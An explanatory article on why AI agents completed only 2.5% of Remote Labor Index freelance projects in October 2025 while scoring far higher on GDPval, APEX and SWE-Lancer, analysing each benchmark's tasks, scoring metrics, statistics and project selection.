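# Why AI agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects in October 2025 while scoring far higher on other job benchmarks

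## The October 2025 result and what the 2.5% counts

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a benchmark for comparing how well AI systems do paid freelance work. It consists of 240 projects that human professionals had already finished, most of them for paying clients, in fields such as 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio, graphic design and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, published it in late October 2025 with the scores of six AI agents. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a desktop, to work through many steps without a person guiding it. The best of the six, a commercial product called Manus, produced work that a client would accept on 2.5% of the projects.

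A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that expert judges found the best model's work as good as or better than a human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks. That is close to parity with people, whereas the best AI scored close to zero on the freelance benchmark, even though both benchmarks use professional work and human judges.

Neither figure describes current systems. By November 2026, the best reported RLI score was 41.3%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Hinchcliffe (2026) gives this score in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, taking it from Anthropic's own published comparisons.

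The index was created because models were improving quickly on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but it was hard to tell from those scores how much paid work they could take over. Scale AI chose freelance projects because each comes with a clear brief, a price and a finished product, so an agent has to do the freelancer's whole job and gets no credit for helping with parts of it. The Center for AI Safety wanted the results to inform policy and business decisions as well as AI research.

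### What one project consists of

Each project includes a brief, which is the client's written description of the work, and the input files the freelancer needed, such as photographs, measurements, a voice recording or a spreadsheet. The deliverable is the file or set of files handed over at the end. Judges compare the AI's deliverable with the reference deliverable, which is the human professional's finished version. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard gives the price and working hours that the professionals reported. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours, while the means are much higher, at $632.60 and 28.9 hours, because a few projects were very large.

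One client wanted marketing animations for a new design of earbuds. The brief lists the features to show: silicone tips, a stem that swaps out for a replaceable battery, a charging case, and a decal that distinguishes left from right. The agent gets three images of the earbuds, one of the battery mechanism and one of the case. From these it has to produce 3D models of the earbuds and the case, and five short video clips that each show a different feature. It is told not to ask questions, and it does not get the reference deliverable. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, failed this project.

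Other projects require much less work. One client wanted two Halloween-themed Facebook advertisements that combined their recipe pictures with a few lines of sale copy and a coupon code. Manus succeeded using an image generator. The two jobs count equally in the headline score.

### Six agents and their scores

A model needs a scaffold, software that gives it tools, files, instructions and limits, before it can open files or run programs. Manus and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent came as finished products with their own scaffolds. The testers ran xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from a command line and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a virtual desktop. They tried GPT-5 both ways and used the better result, from the command line, as its main score.

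| Agent | Automation rate | Projects accepted, of 240 | Elo | Dollars earned | Share of $143,991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 509 | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | 468 | $858 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | 441 | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5, command line | 1.7% | 4 | 436 | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | 454 | $520 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5, desktop | 0.8% | 2 | 431 | $858 | 0.6% |
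| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | 411 | $210 | 0.1% |

The automation rate is the headline metric. Judges compare the AI's deliverable with the reference and give it one of three ratings. A 1 means that it falls short of the reference, so that a reasonable client would not accept it. A 2 means that it satisfies the brief as well as the reference does and that the client would accept it, and a 3 means that it is also better than the reference overall. Three separate evaluations decide each case by majority. Then:

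automation rate = (projects with a rating of 2 or 3) ÷ (all projects)

Projects get no partial credit. An earbuds submission with four good clips and the fifth missing would most likely get a 1, and would then count the same as an empty folder. Projects also count equally regardless of price. A $200 project and the most expensive one in the set, at $22,500, each change the rate by 0.4 of a percentage point.

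Manus completed six projects, or 2.5%, so the ranking is based on very small counts. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed five, GPT-5 four, ChatGPT agent three, and Gemini 2.5 Pro two.

The column of counts depends on the number of projects scored, and Scale AI's description of that number doesn't quite match its scores. On its leaderboard, Scale AI says that all the quantitative scores come from 230 private projects and that the other ten were released to the public as examples. But the scores listed there are 2.50%, 2.08%, 1.67%, 1.25% and 0.83%, which are 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 divided by 240. Out of 230 projects, six successes would be 2.61% and five would be 2.17%. Later results also fit 240. The July 2026 version of Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard has entries of 4.17%, 6.25% and 8.33%, or 10, 15 and 20 projects. In the same month, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元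 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the testers had got through only 218 of 240 projects with one newer model, which also implies that they score the full set.

The ten public projects therefore seem to be counted in the score. This hardly affects the 2.5%, because the change of denominator shifts it by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the six agents had little chance to train on the public projects, which were released at the same time as the results. Later models have had more chance to do so, although ten projects could add at most 4.2 points to any model's score.

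### How firm the 2.5% is

Scale AI prints "±0.00" beside each automation rate and notes that the metric has no confidence interval. That is fair if the rate describes only these 240 deliverables. The judges accepted six of them, and a complete count has no sampling error.

Most readers want to know how often the agent would succeed at freelance projects of this kind. The 240 projects are a sample for estimating that rate, and six successes are too few to estimate it precisely. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions that is well suited to small counts, runs from about 1.2% to 5.3%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had two successes, it runs from 0.2% to 3.0%, so the intervals for the highest and lowest scores in the table overlap.

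Because all six agents attempted the same projects, a paired comparison can detect a difference between two agents even when their intervals overlap. But even a paired comparison gives little support for the ranking. In the case most favourable to Manus, both of Gemini's successes were among Manus's six, so the two agents differed on four projects, all in Manus's favour. Two equally good agents that differed on four projects would produce a split that lopsided, in either direction, one time in eight. If Gemini completed a project that Manus didn't, the evidence for a difference is weaker. The October 2025 automation rates support the claim that all six agents were near zero, but they provide almost no evidence about which was best.

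The interval would apply to freelance work in general only if the projects were a random sample of it, but the makers selected them by a list of criteria. The interval also leaves out variation between runs. These models give different output each time, so a second run on the same projects would probably not reproduce the same six successes.

Errors by the evaluators could also have affected the score. They probably didn't count failures as successes, because the benchmark's makers rechecked every deliverable they accepted. Wrong rejections are harder to rule out. Two of the study's researchers regraded one randomly chosen AI deliverable from each of 50 projects and found no case in which the evaluators had wrongly preferred the human's work. With no errors in 50, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. Across 240 projects, that would be as many as 14 good deliverables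 wrongly rejected, more than twice the number that Manus had accepted. Nothing in the check suggests that this happened, but an error rate too small to matter much for a score of 50% could substantially change a score of 2.5%.

None of this comes close to explaining the gap with GDPval. The top of the Wilson interval is about a ninth of GDPval's 47.6%. Adding all 14 hypothetical rejections to Manus's six completed projects would give 20, or 8.3%. The gap must come from differences in what the two benchmarks contain, how the judges scored the work and how the systems ran.

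### Elo, dollars earned and autoflation

The makers knew that a metric on which everyone scores close to zero can't show much progress, and they reported three others alongside it.

Elo, a rating system that comes from chess, measures how the agents compare with one another, including on projects that all of them failed. Evaluators look at two AI deliverables for the same project, with the human reference at hand, and decide which is closer to something a client would accept. If both are already acceptable, the better overall quality decides. Each pair of agents met on at least ten projects, with a median of 25. A statistical model (the Bradley-Terry model) then turns all these preferences, together with the comparisons against the human work, into one rating per agent. The makers fixed the human baseline at 1,000 and set the scale so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

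chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Manus had an Elo score of 509, 98 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gives it about a 64% chance of having the better deliverable on a given project. Elo shows the gap between them more clearly than the automation rate, where they differed by only four projects. ChatGPT agent is third by Elo but fifth by automation rate, so its failed projects were apparently closer to acceptable than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.

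Elo is less useful for judging how far the agents were from human work. Manus scored 491 points below the human baseline, a gap that implies about one win in 18 comparisons. Counted directly, Manus matched or beat the human on one project in 40. A single Elo scale has to fit every comparison at once, and it fits less accurately at the extremes. The direct count is a better guide to whether a client would accept the work.

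Dollars earned adds up what the human professionals' versions cost, over the projects where the agent succeeded:

dollars earned = sum of the human prices of all accepted projects

The $1,720 credited to Manus is what the human versions of its accepted projects cost, out of $143,991 for the whole set. Nobody paid Manus this money. Scale AI describes the total as what the freelancers earned, which is roughly right, although some of the prices are a professional's estimate of a fair charge for redoing the work. About 5% of the projects have no price.

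By value, Manus completed 1.2% of the work, about half its share by number. Its successes averaged $287 if all six had a price, against a mean of $632.60 for the set. Six successes are too few to show that the agent could only manage the cheap jobs. The median project cost $200, and a few expensive projects raise the mean considerably. Prices in the set follow a roughly log-normal distribution, with many small values and a long tail of large ones. Six projects drawn at random from such a distribution, with this mean and median, would cost less than $1,720 in total roughly three times in ten.

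The other agents' earnings are just as erratic. Grok 4 earned $858 from five projects, and GPT-5 on the desktop earned the same amount from two. If any of them had completed the $22,500 project, its share of the total project value would have risen by almost 16 percentage points.

The fourth metric, which the makers call "autoflation", treats the 240 projects like the basket of goods in a consumer price index and tracks how much cheaper the basket becomes as AI improves. For each project it takes the cheapest way of getting an acceptable result, whether from the human or from any of the AI agents so far:

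autoflation = 1 − (cost of the basket using the cheapest acceptable method for each project) ÷ (cost of the basket using humans only)

Autoflation counts a project at the human price if no agent can complete it, and at the cost of running the agent if one can. The average AI deliverable cost $2.34 to generate, and none cost more than $30. Because autoflation pools the successes of all agents, it can be higher than the share of total project value that any single agent earned. It is at least a little over 1%, from Manus's six projects alone. If no two agents had completed the same project, the combined earnings in the table would come to $6,626, or 4.6% of the total, so autoflation can't be higher than that.

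On its leaderboard Scale AI replaces autoflation with "cost savings", which is a different quantity despite the similar purpose. It covers one agent at a time and averages the percentage saved on each project, with a failure counting as a saving of zero:

cost savings = average over all projects of (1 − AI cost ÷ human price), or 0 where the agent fails

A $50 job and a $5,000 job carry the same weight in this average. An accepted deliverable typically cost a few dollars, compared with a human price in the hundreds, so the saving on each success is close to 100%. For the October 2025 agents, the result is therefore almost equal to the automation rate, and for Manus it is slightly under 2.5%.

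## Benchmarks that gave much higher scores, and how they work

Four other benchmarks test AI on professional work. OpenAI made GDPval and SWE-Lancer. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write training and test material for AI developers, made APEX and APEX-Agents. In autumn 2025, the best scores on GDPval, SWE-Lancer and APEX ranged from 47.6% to about 80%. APEX-Agents came out in January 2026.

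### GDPval

OpenAI chose the occupations for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it looked for the mostly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages. It had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label every task that the US Department of Labor lists for an occupation, and kept the occupation if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. This gave 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year, from lawyers and nurses to concierges and private detectives. RLI instead started from individual projects. Scale AI says the RLI team collected 550 finished projects from 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and kept the 240 that passed its checks.

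GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. OpenAI released 220 of them, five per occupation, and expert graders scored the models on those. The task writers had at least four years of experience in their occupation and 14 on average. Each wrote a request like those they get at work, attached any files it needed, and supplied a finished deliverable. Other experts then reviewed each task, five times on average, and sent it back for revision.

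The realism of the tasks is debatable. Patwardhan and colleagues describe them as built from actual work products. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) of the research group Epoch AI class them as devised by experts and consider RLI more realistic, because its projects are jobs that freelancers had already completed. A task written for a test, then revised over several rounds until reviewers find it clear, probably has fewer unresolved details than the original job did.

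In one of the tasks, the AI acts as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii and writes a standard operating procedure for reserving the club's guest houses, which prospective members can use while they buy or build a home. It gets two Word documents, one with the reservation steps and the other with the screenshots. It must return a single PDF, professionally branded and suitable for print and screen, that the rest of the concierge team can follow. A bad layout or a missed step would ruin the PDF, but the two files contain all the content. The earbuds project in RLI also comes with everything the client had, but the agent must still build and animate the 3D models.

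Most GDPval tasks are compact in this way. The median public task comes with one reference file and requires one file in return, usually a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. The request contains the full context, and the AI gets one attempt, with no chance to ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this context matters by shortening the requests to an average of 42% of their original length. They removed hints such as where in a file to find the data, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

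Human completion time is usually given as seven hours, but the study contains several figures. Patwardhan and colleagues use 404 minutes, or 6.7 hours, for the public tasks when they calculate savings. Their summary statistics give a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of five for the public tasks, and a mean of 8.6 hours and a median of four for the full set. The task writers reported these times themselves rather than being timed, and reviewers corrected obvious errors. RLI projects take more than twice as long by either measure, with a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5.

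The two benchmarks are closer in the dollar value of their tasks. The median public GDPval task is worth $175, and the median RLI project is worth $200. The comparison is loose because OpenAI calculated GDPval values by multiplying estimated hours by the median wage in the occupation, whereas most RLI prices are what a client paid.

Graders from the relevant occupation looked at the request and files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. OpenAI ran each model three times on each task, and three graders compared each result with the human expert's version, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated as good as or better than the human's. The nine comparisons for each task aren't independent, but even if together they gave no more information than one, the 95% interval from 220 tasks would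 be roughly 41% to 54%, far above RLI's 2.5%.

Some GDPval tasks may have become easier since they were written. Brand and Burnham found that more than half of the tasks involve research and about 5% assume a date that has since passed. One requires an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, which a model with web access could now look up. If models used to fail all the tasks with past dates and now succeed at all of them, their scores would rise by about five percentage points.

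The scores have risen by far more than five points. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham. In April, the launch table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 84.9%, its predecessor GPT-5.4 at 83.0%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%.

That seems to be the latest official win-or-tie rate. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed a different measure, GDPval-AA v2, from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Brand and Burnham explain that in the original GDPval-AA, an AI judge compares models' outputs on the public tasks with one another. The comparisons include no human work, so the resulting Elo ratings can't show how often a model matches an expert. They do show that progress continued. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 1,760 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,494. If the scale follows the usual chess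 convention, Fable 5 would win about four in five comparisons against GPT-5.5, which matched or beat experts 84.9% of the time. The score tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, include neither a GDPval win-or-tie rate nor a GDPval-AA rating.

### APEX and APEX-Agents

Mercor published *The AI Productivity Index*, or APEX, in the same month as GDPval. Its first version had 200 cases in investment banking, management consulting, law and primary medical care. Professionals from those fields wrote the cases, each with supporting documents and a rubric listing separate requirements for a good answer. The AI reads the material and writes a response, which another AI model checks against the rubric. GPT-5 scored highest, at 64.2%, and was still first, at 67%, when Mercor enlarged the set to 400 cases.

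An APEX score is an average of partial marks. A memo that meets 16 of 25 requirements gets 64%, even if a client would have rejected it for missing one of the other nine. GPT-5 scored 64.2%, so it must have met every requirement in fewer than 64.2% of the cases, unless all its other answers scored zero.

APEX-Agents is a harder test in which the AI has to find its own material. Brand and Burnham describe its 480 public tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The agent works in a simulated office computer with files and applications, many of them irrelevant to the job, including duplicates, half-finished projects and other clients' papers. In one task, it has to work out the present value of what shareholders would receive if a company converted into a real estate investment trust. The file system contains the model sheet along with files on unrelated companies. Another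 task asks whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. The agent has no web access. About 90% of the tasks end in a text answer rather than a file, and an AI judge marks it against a rubric, this time to decide whether the agent passed the whole task.

These tasks take professionals about two hours on average, the shortest time of any benchmark here with a good figure. Even so, the best score in February 2026 was only 30%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Mercor had used AI models to help revise the tasks and make them harder, and Brand and Burnham couldn't tell how much less the tasks resembled ordinary office work as a result. They also suspect that the setup held the models back, because many of its 79 tools merely wrap common programming libraries that the models could probably have used better directly.

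In February 2026, the best models scored 74% on GDPval's seven-hour tasks but 30% on APEX-Agents' two-hour tasks. Task length alone therefore doesn't explain which of these benchmarks are harder, though it may contribute to the gap between RLI and GDPval.

### SWE-Lancer

SWE-Lancer is the benchmark most similar to RLI because it also consists of jobs that clients paid freelancers to do. Samuel Miserendino and three colleagues at OpenAI published it in February 2025. It contains 1,488 software jobs that the expense-management company Expensify had posted on Upwork, the same marketplace that supplied RLI's freelancers. The payouts total $1 million and range from $50 for a small bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature.

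The benchmark has engineering jobs and management jobs. In an engineering job, the AI gets a description of a problem and the company's code from before the problem was fixed, and has to write the fix. Automated tests then click through the affected screens as a user would, and the job counts only if every test passes. In a management job, the AI reads several freelancers' proposals for solving a problem and picks one, without producing any work of its own. It succeeds if the real manager chose the same proposal, so guessing sometimes works.

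SWE-Lancer doesn't give hours of work that can be compared with those in the other benchmarks. The issues often stayed open for weeks, but much of that was discussion and waiting, and a typical fix changes only a few files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the first tests, completing 26.2% of the engineering jobs and 44.9% of the management jobs in the public part of the benchmark. It would have earned about $208,000 of the $500,800 on offer there. By November 2025 OpenAI reported 79.9% on the engineering jobs for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version of its model specialised for programming, and in February 2026 it reported 81.4% for GPT-5.3-Codex. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 that April, its coding results no longer included SWE-Lancer.

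When RLI came out in autumn 2025, an agent could already complete most of the paid jobs in SWE-Lancer, a set drawn from the same marketplace. Those jobs were all software changes to a single company's product, and automated tests decided the outcome. This rules out the explanation that agents completed only 2.5% of RLI projects because paid freelance work is beyond them.

### The five benchmarks side by side

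| | RLI | GDPval | APEX | APEX-Agents | SWE-Lancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | OpenAI | Mercor | Mercor | OpenAI |
| Tasks | 240 | 1,320, of which 220 public | 200, later 400 | 480 | 1,488 |
| Where they come from | Finished freelance projects | Experts, from their own work | Experts | Experts, revised to be hard | Paid freelance software jobs |
| What the AI receives | Brief and input files | Request, often with files | Request and documents | Request and a cluttered file system | Problem and code, or rival proposals |
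| What it returns | Finished files, often 3D, video or audio | Mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides | Written answer | Mostly a written answer | Code change, or a choice |
| Mean human time | 28.9 hours | 7 to 9.5 hours | A few hours | 2 hours | No comparable figure |
| What the score counts | Projects accepted | Comparisons won or tied | Rubric marks earned | Tasks passed | Jobs passed |
| Best in autumn 2025 | 2.5% | 47.6% | 64.2% | Not yet published | 79.9% (engineering jobs) |
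| Latest score | 41.3% (November 2026) | 84.9% (April 2026) | 67% (400 cases) | 30% (February 2026) | 81.4% (February 2026) |

The latest scores differ in age by up to a year, and the older ones are a poor guide to how current models perform. The 41.3% that Hinchcliffe gives for RLI is from a model released nine months after the one that scored 30% on APEX-Agents, so these scores don't show that freelance projects have become easier for AI than two-hour office tasks.

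### The same model on different benchmarks

Manus scored 2.5% on RLI, while Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 47.6% on GDPval, wasn't among the six agents tested on RLI. Part of the gap that made RLI's result look so odd could in principle have come from the different models. Comparing one model's scores on several benchmarks removes that possibility.

| Model | RLI | GDPval | Another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
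| GPT-5 | 1.7% | About 40% | APEX: 64.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% and 2.5% | 71%, or 74% for the Pro version | SWE-Lancer engineering jobs: 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | No official score | APEX-Agents: 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 84.9% | |

GPT-5's GDPval score can safely be read as about 40%. Patwardhan and colleagues list a "win rate" of 39.0%, which they define as the share of comparisons in which graders rated the model's work better than the human's. Read literally, this excludes ties, so the win-or-tie rate would be higher, but it can't be much higher. *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, a TechCrunch report reprinted by BusinessGhana, gives GPT-4o 13.7% with ties included and GPT-5 nearly three times as much, which is at most about 41%. The study's own table lists GPT-4o at 12.5%, close to the TechCrunch figure.

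GPT-5's score on GDPval was therefore about 24 times its score on RLI. The ratio between the two headline scores is slightly smaller, at 19, so the choice of models explains none of the gap.

The contrast with SWE-Lancer is sharpest for GPT-5.2. OpenAI reported that the model completed 74.6% of SWE-Lancer's engineering jobs, but it completed only five or six of RLI's 240 projects. Both benchmarks consist of past freelance jobs and give no partial credit.

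The two benchmarks ran GPT-5.2 at different settings. On RLI, Scale AI lists it once at its default setting and once at "medium", a limit on how much the model reasons before it acts. GDPval's 71% comes from the highest setting, "xhigh", and the 74% from a more expensive variant of the model. Patwardhan and colleagues found that more reasoning raises GDPval scores, so some of the 70 points probably comes from the higher setting. For a sense of scale, their other adjustments together raised GPT-5's win rate by about five points: a prompt telling it to check its files, better tools, and a choice of the best of four attempts.

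Opus 4.6 ran on RLI inside Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and on APEX-Agents inside Mercor's own scaffold. If the 79 tools in Mercor's scaffold lowered its APEX-Agents score, the true gap between that score and its lower RLI score is larger than the table shows.

For GPT-5.5, the test settings were in some ways more favorable on RLI than on GDPval. 新智元 reports that RLI's testers gave the models in that round far more time and added a second agent to review the work and send it back for correction. With this help, GPT-5.5 completed 15 projects, or one in 16. On GDPval, experts rated its work as good as or better than a professional's in more than five out of six comparisons. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the GDPval score rose by about 45 points, while the RLI score rose by less than five.

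### What parity means in a win-or-tie rate

The percentages in these tables use different units. RLI's is a share of projects, APEX's is a share of marks, and GDPval's is a share of contests against a person. GDPval's 47.6% is the easiest to misread, because it sounds like nearly half of the work.

A win rate measures how one worker's output compares with another's, not how many tasks either did acceptably. Suppose two equally good accountants do the same 100 tasks, and a third accountant, who doesn't know whose work is whose, picks the better version of each. If there are no ties, each of the two will win about 50 times, whether they both did every task well or both botched every task to the same degree.

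Ties move the line that marks equality. If *t* is the share of comparisons that end in a tie, two equal competitors split the rest, and each has:

win-or-tie rate at equal skill = (1 − *t*) ÷ 2 + *t* = (1 + *t*) ÷ 2

Without ties this is 50%. With ties it is higher, because a tie counts in full for both sides. The alternative is to give half a tie to each side, and then equal skill always comes out at 50%:

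score with ties split = wins + ties ÷ 2

Brand and Burnham give the breakdown for two versions of GPT-5.2, which shows how much ties affect the scores. The Pro version won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, for a score of 74%. With that many ties, equal skill would give 57%, so Pro was 17 points above parity. The standard version at its highest setting won 50% and tied 21%, for a score of 71%, which was only 10.5 points above its parity level of 60.5%. Counting each tie as half a win gives the two versions 67% and 60.5%, a gap of 6.5 points instead of 3. On its 2026 conference poster, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) compares win-plus-tie rates with a parity line of 50%, which slightly favors the models.

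Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% counts ties as wins, so the human expert won the other 52.4% outright. By this measure, the model was slightly worse than the experts.

How much of the work could then be handed over? The rate could mislead in either direction. A deliverable that loses to an expert's may still be usable, and one that wins may have beaten a poor human version. And an employer doesn't know in advance which tasks the AI will do well, so someone has to check all of them. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what this does to the savings. In their simplest realistic scenario, an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if it isn't good enough:

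expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

For the public tasks, an expert takes 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 takes about four and a half minutes. With its win rate of 39.0%, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which saves the expert 44 minutes, or 11%. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would make the expert slower, because reviewing its bad work would take more time than it saved. The expert breaks even at a win rate of about 27%.

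Patwardhan and colleagues had no cost data for Claude, but the same formula gives a rough estimate. At Claude's 47.6%, ignoring the few minutes the model needs, the expected time is about 321 minutes, a saving of about a fifth. This is probably too pessimistic in one respect, since an expert would often repair a nearly good draft rather than start again. But it also leaves out rare mistakes that do far more harm than the time saved is worth.

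Windfall Trust's newsletter *Brief #1* presented GDPval and RLI as a disagreement between OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety over how much remote work AI could automate. If the units are read this way, there was less disagreement, because GDPval's 47.6% did not estimate automation. But that doesn't mean the gap is only a result of how the scores are calculated. Brand and Burnham consider the win-or-tie rate the GDPval figure most directly comparable with RLI's automation rate, since RLI's judges also ask whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's.

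RLI's Elo ratings can be roughly converted to GDPval's unit. GPT-5 had 436 points against a human baseline of 1,000, so by the Elo formula it should win just under 4% of comparisons with the professional's work. Elo is imprecise this far from the baseline, as the figures for Manus showed. On GDPval, GPT-5's rate against professionals was about 40%. Using the same unit for both benchmarks therefore reduces the ratio between its scores from 24 to about ten, but most of the gap remains unexplained.

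## Which kinds of work each benchmark contains

GDPval consists mostly of research and writing for office occupations, and the AI usually returns a document or a spreadsheet. About three quarters of RLI's projects call for video, 3D models, graphics, sound, games or building designs. An agent that writes well but can't animate would score much higher on GDPval than on RLI, even if the tasks took equally long and the same people judged them. RLI selected its projects in several steps, one of which deliberately removed work that AI could already do.

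### From 64 freelance categories to 240 projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from Upwork's list of 64 job categories, which are grouped into 12 broad fields such as law and design. They preferred this list to O\*NET, the US Labor Department database that OpenAI used for GDPval, because O\*NET describes the continuing duties of long-term jobs. Even O\*NET's most detailed entries can be as general as "Read materials to determine needed actions", which fits almost any project.

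They then removed categories under nine rules. A freelancer had to be able to do the work remotely, alone, and as a project with an end. The work couldn't require contact with the client or use of the client's live services, such as testing a website. It couldn't involve scraping websites that forbid bots or have little traffic. Evaluators had to be able to judge the result immediately, which ruled out search engine optimisation, and to view it in a web browser, which ruled out desktop applications. The remaining rule excluded content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many such projects, and most legal work, because of the personal information in it.

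The study lists 18 excluded categories, which should leave 46, but it reports 43 remaining in one place and 45 in another.

For each eligible category, the team posted a job on Upwork and hired freelancers to supply examples of their past work. The 358 freelancers supplied 550 projects. On average, they had completed 89 jobs and worked 2,341 hours through the site. The team paid them between $15 and $200 for a copy of each project, with an average of $41. Freelancers had to confirm that they had the right to sell the work, so projects done under confidentiality agreements are probably missing.

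Brand and Burnham mention the $41 when they raise the worry that contributors may have had too little incentive to make tasks realistic. This seems less serious for RLI than for benchmarks whose tasks experts write from scratch, because most RLI freelancers had a real brief and real files to hand over. They could still leave out something the client had told them in a call.

Reviewers checked that each brief and its files were complete, replaced company names and logos with invented ones, and asked freelancers for missing material or sharper images. They dropped projects that needed human interaction or came in formats the viewer couldn't show. This left 207 projects from the Upwork categories. Freelancers supplied another seven from outside those categories or on commission. The team found 33 more online and got their creators' permission to use them, along with their prices and working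 hours. The three groups add up to 247 projects rather than the benchmark's 240, perhaps because the team removed some at the end.

About one project in seven came from outside Upwork. The team picked these as high-quality examples of digital work, so the human-made versions may be harder for an AI to match.

The final set covers 23 categories by the makers' count. It contains nothing from accounting and bookkeeping, financial planning, editing and proofreading, or scripts and utilities, although none of these is on the list of exclusions. At least 20 eligible categories ended up with no projects. Mazeika and colleagues say their filtering shifted the mix only slightly, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of almost half the eligible categories unless those categories had supplied very few projects to begin with.

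### Exclusions that make the test easier, and one that makes it harder

RLI is easier than much real freelance work because it leaves out client contact, teamwork and live services. The agent never has to deal with a client who changes the brief halfway, agree on a plan with a colleague, or change a website while customers are using it. The completeness check also makes the work easier, because the agent never discovers that the client forgot to send a measurement. But the lack of client contact can also make a project harder, since a client who answered questions or commented on a draft would sometimes help the agent complete a project it failed alone.

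These exclusions can't explain why agents did so much worse on RLI than on GDPval, because GDPval has similar ones. Patwardhan and colleagues left out physical work and tasks that involve communication between people, personal information, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Both benchmarks also give the AI a complete request and one chance to hand in the work.

RLI's exclusion of writing is different, because GDPval has plenty of it. Mazeika and colleagues removed three whole categories from RLI: content writing, professional and business writing, and sales and marketing copywriting. They reasoned that projects AI could already do would provide little information. That is sensible for a test meant to track progress over several years, since a project every agent passes doesn't help to compare them. But it also means the 2.5% understates the share of all freelance projects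 that agents could do in October 2025. The rule applied only to whole categories, and Mazeika and colleagues did not remove individual projects from other categories just because a model had solved them.

Excluding the three writing categories could have lowered the headline figure considerably, but restoring a plausible amount of writing would have closed little of the gap with GDPval. If those categories had supplied a tenth of the projects and Manus had passed half of them, its score would have been 0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 7.3%, almost three times the published figure. Even if Manus had passed every writing project, writing would have had to make up 46% of the set for its score to reach GDPval's 47.6%.

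RLI also excludes desktop and back-end programs, which don't run in the evaluators' web viewer, and mobile development. Agents were completing most of the engineering jobs in SWE-Lancer by late 2025, which suggests that at least some of the excluded software work would have raised the RLI score.

Upwork, by contrast, chose easier projects for its own benchmark, the Human+Agent Productivity Index. It took more than 300 completed fixed-price projects from its marketplace, including writing and translation, and kept to simple, well-defined ones that agents had a reasonable chance of completing. Nine in ten had budgets between $10 and $200. Upwork deliberately left out complex and open-ended jobs, which it says are typical of the vast majority of work on its site. Two sets of real projects from the same marketplace can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, depending on how they were chosen.

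### Videos and 3D models, or documents and spreadsheets

The largest groups of projects in RLI are all in creative or technical design. Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index*, an article about the benchmark, gives their shares as 13% video and animation, 12% 3D modelling, 11% graphic design, 10% game development, 10% audio, 7% architecture and 6% product design. Mazeika and colleagues chart music composition separately from other audio, at roughly 6%. Together, music and other audio would be the most common kind of work, at about 16% of projects.

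One freelance project is to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a specific list of instruments. Another is to build a browser game in which falling objects merge when they match. The game has to follow basic physics, work on phones and computers, include music and sound effects, and stay under five megabytes. A client wanted three bathroom designs with rendered views, six furniture layouts, and drawings of the lighting, sockets and floors for an apartment. The evaluators' viewer opens video, audio, architectural models, layered Photoshop images, MIDI files and flashcard decks.

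Typical GDPval tasks require quite different files. Brand and Burnham describe three of these tasks. An account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a price quote in Excel. A supervisor at a detective agency combines two investigators' reports on an insurance claim into a PDF. A government service representative answers a question about a retirement savings plan by email.

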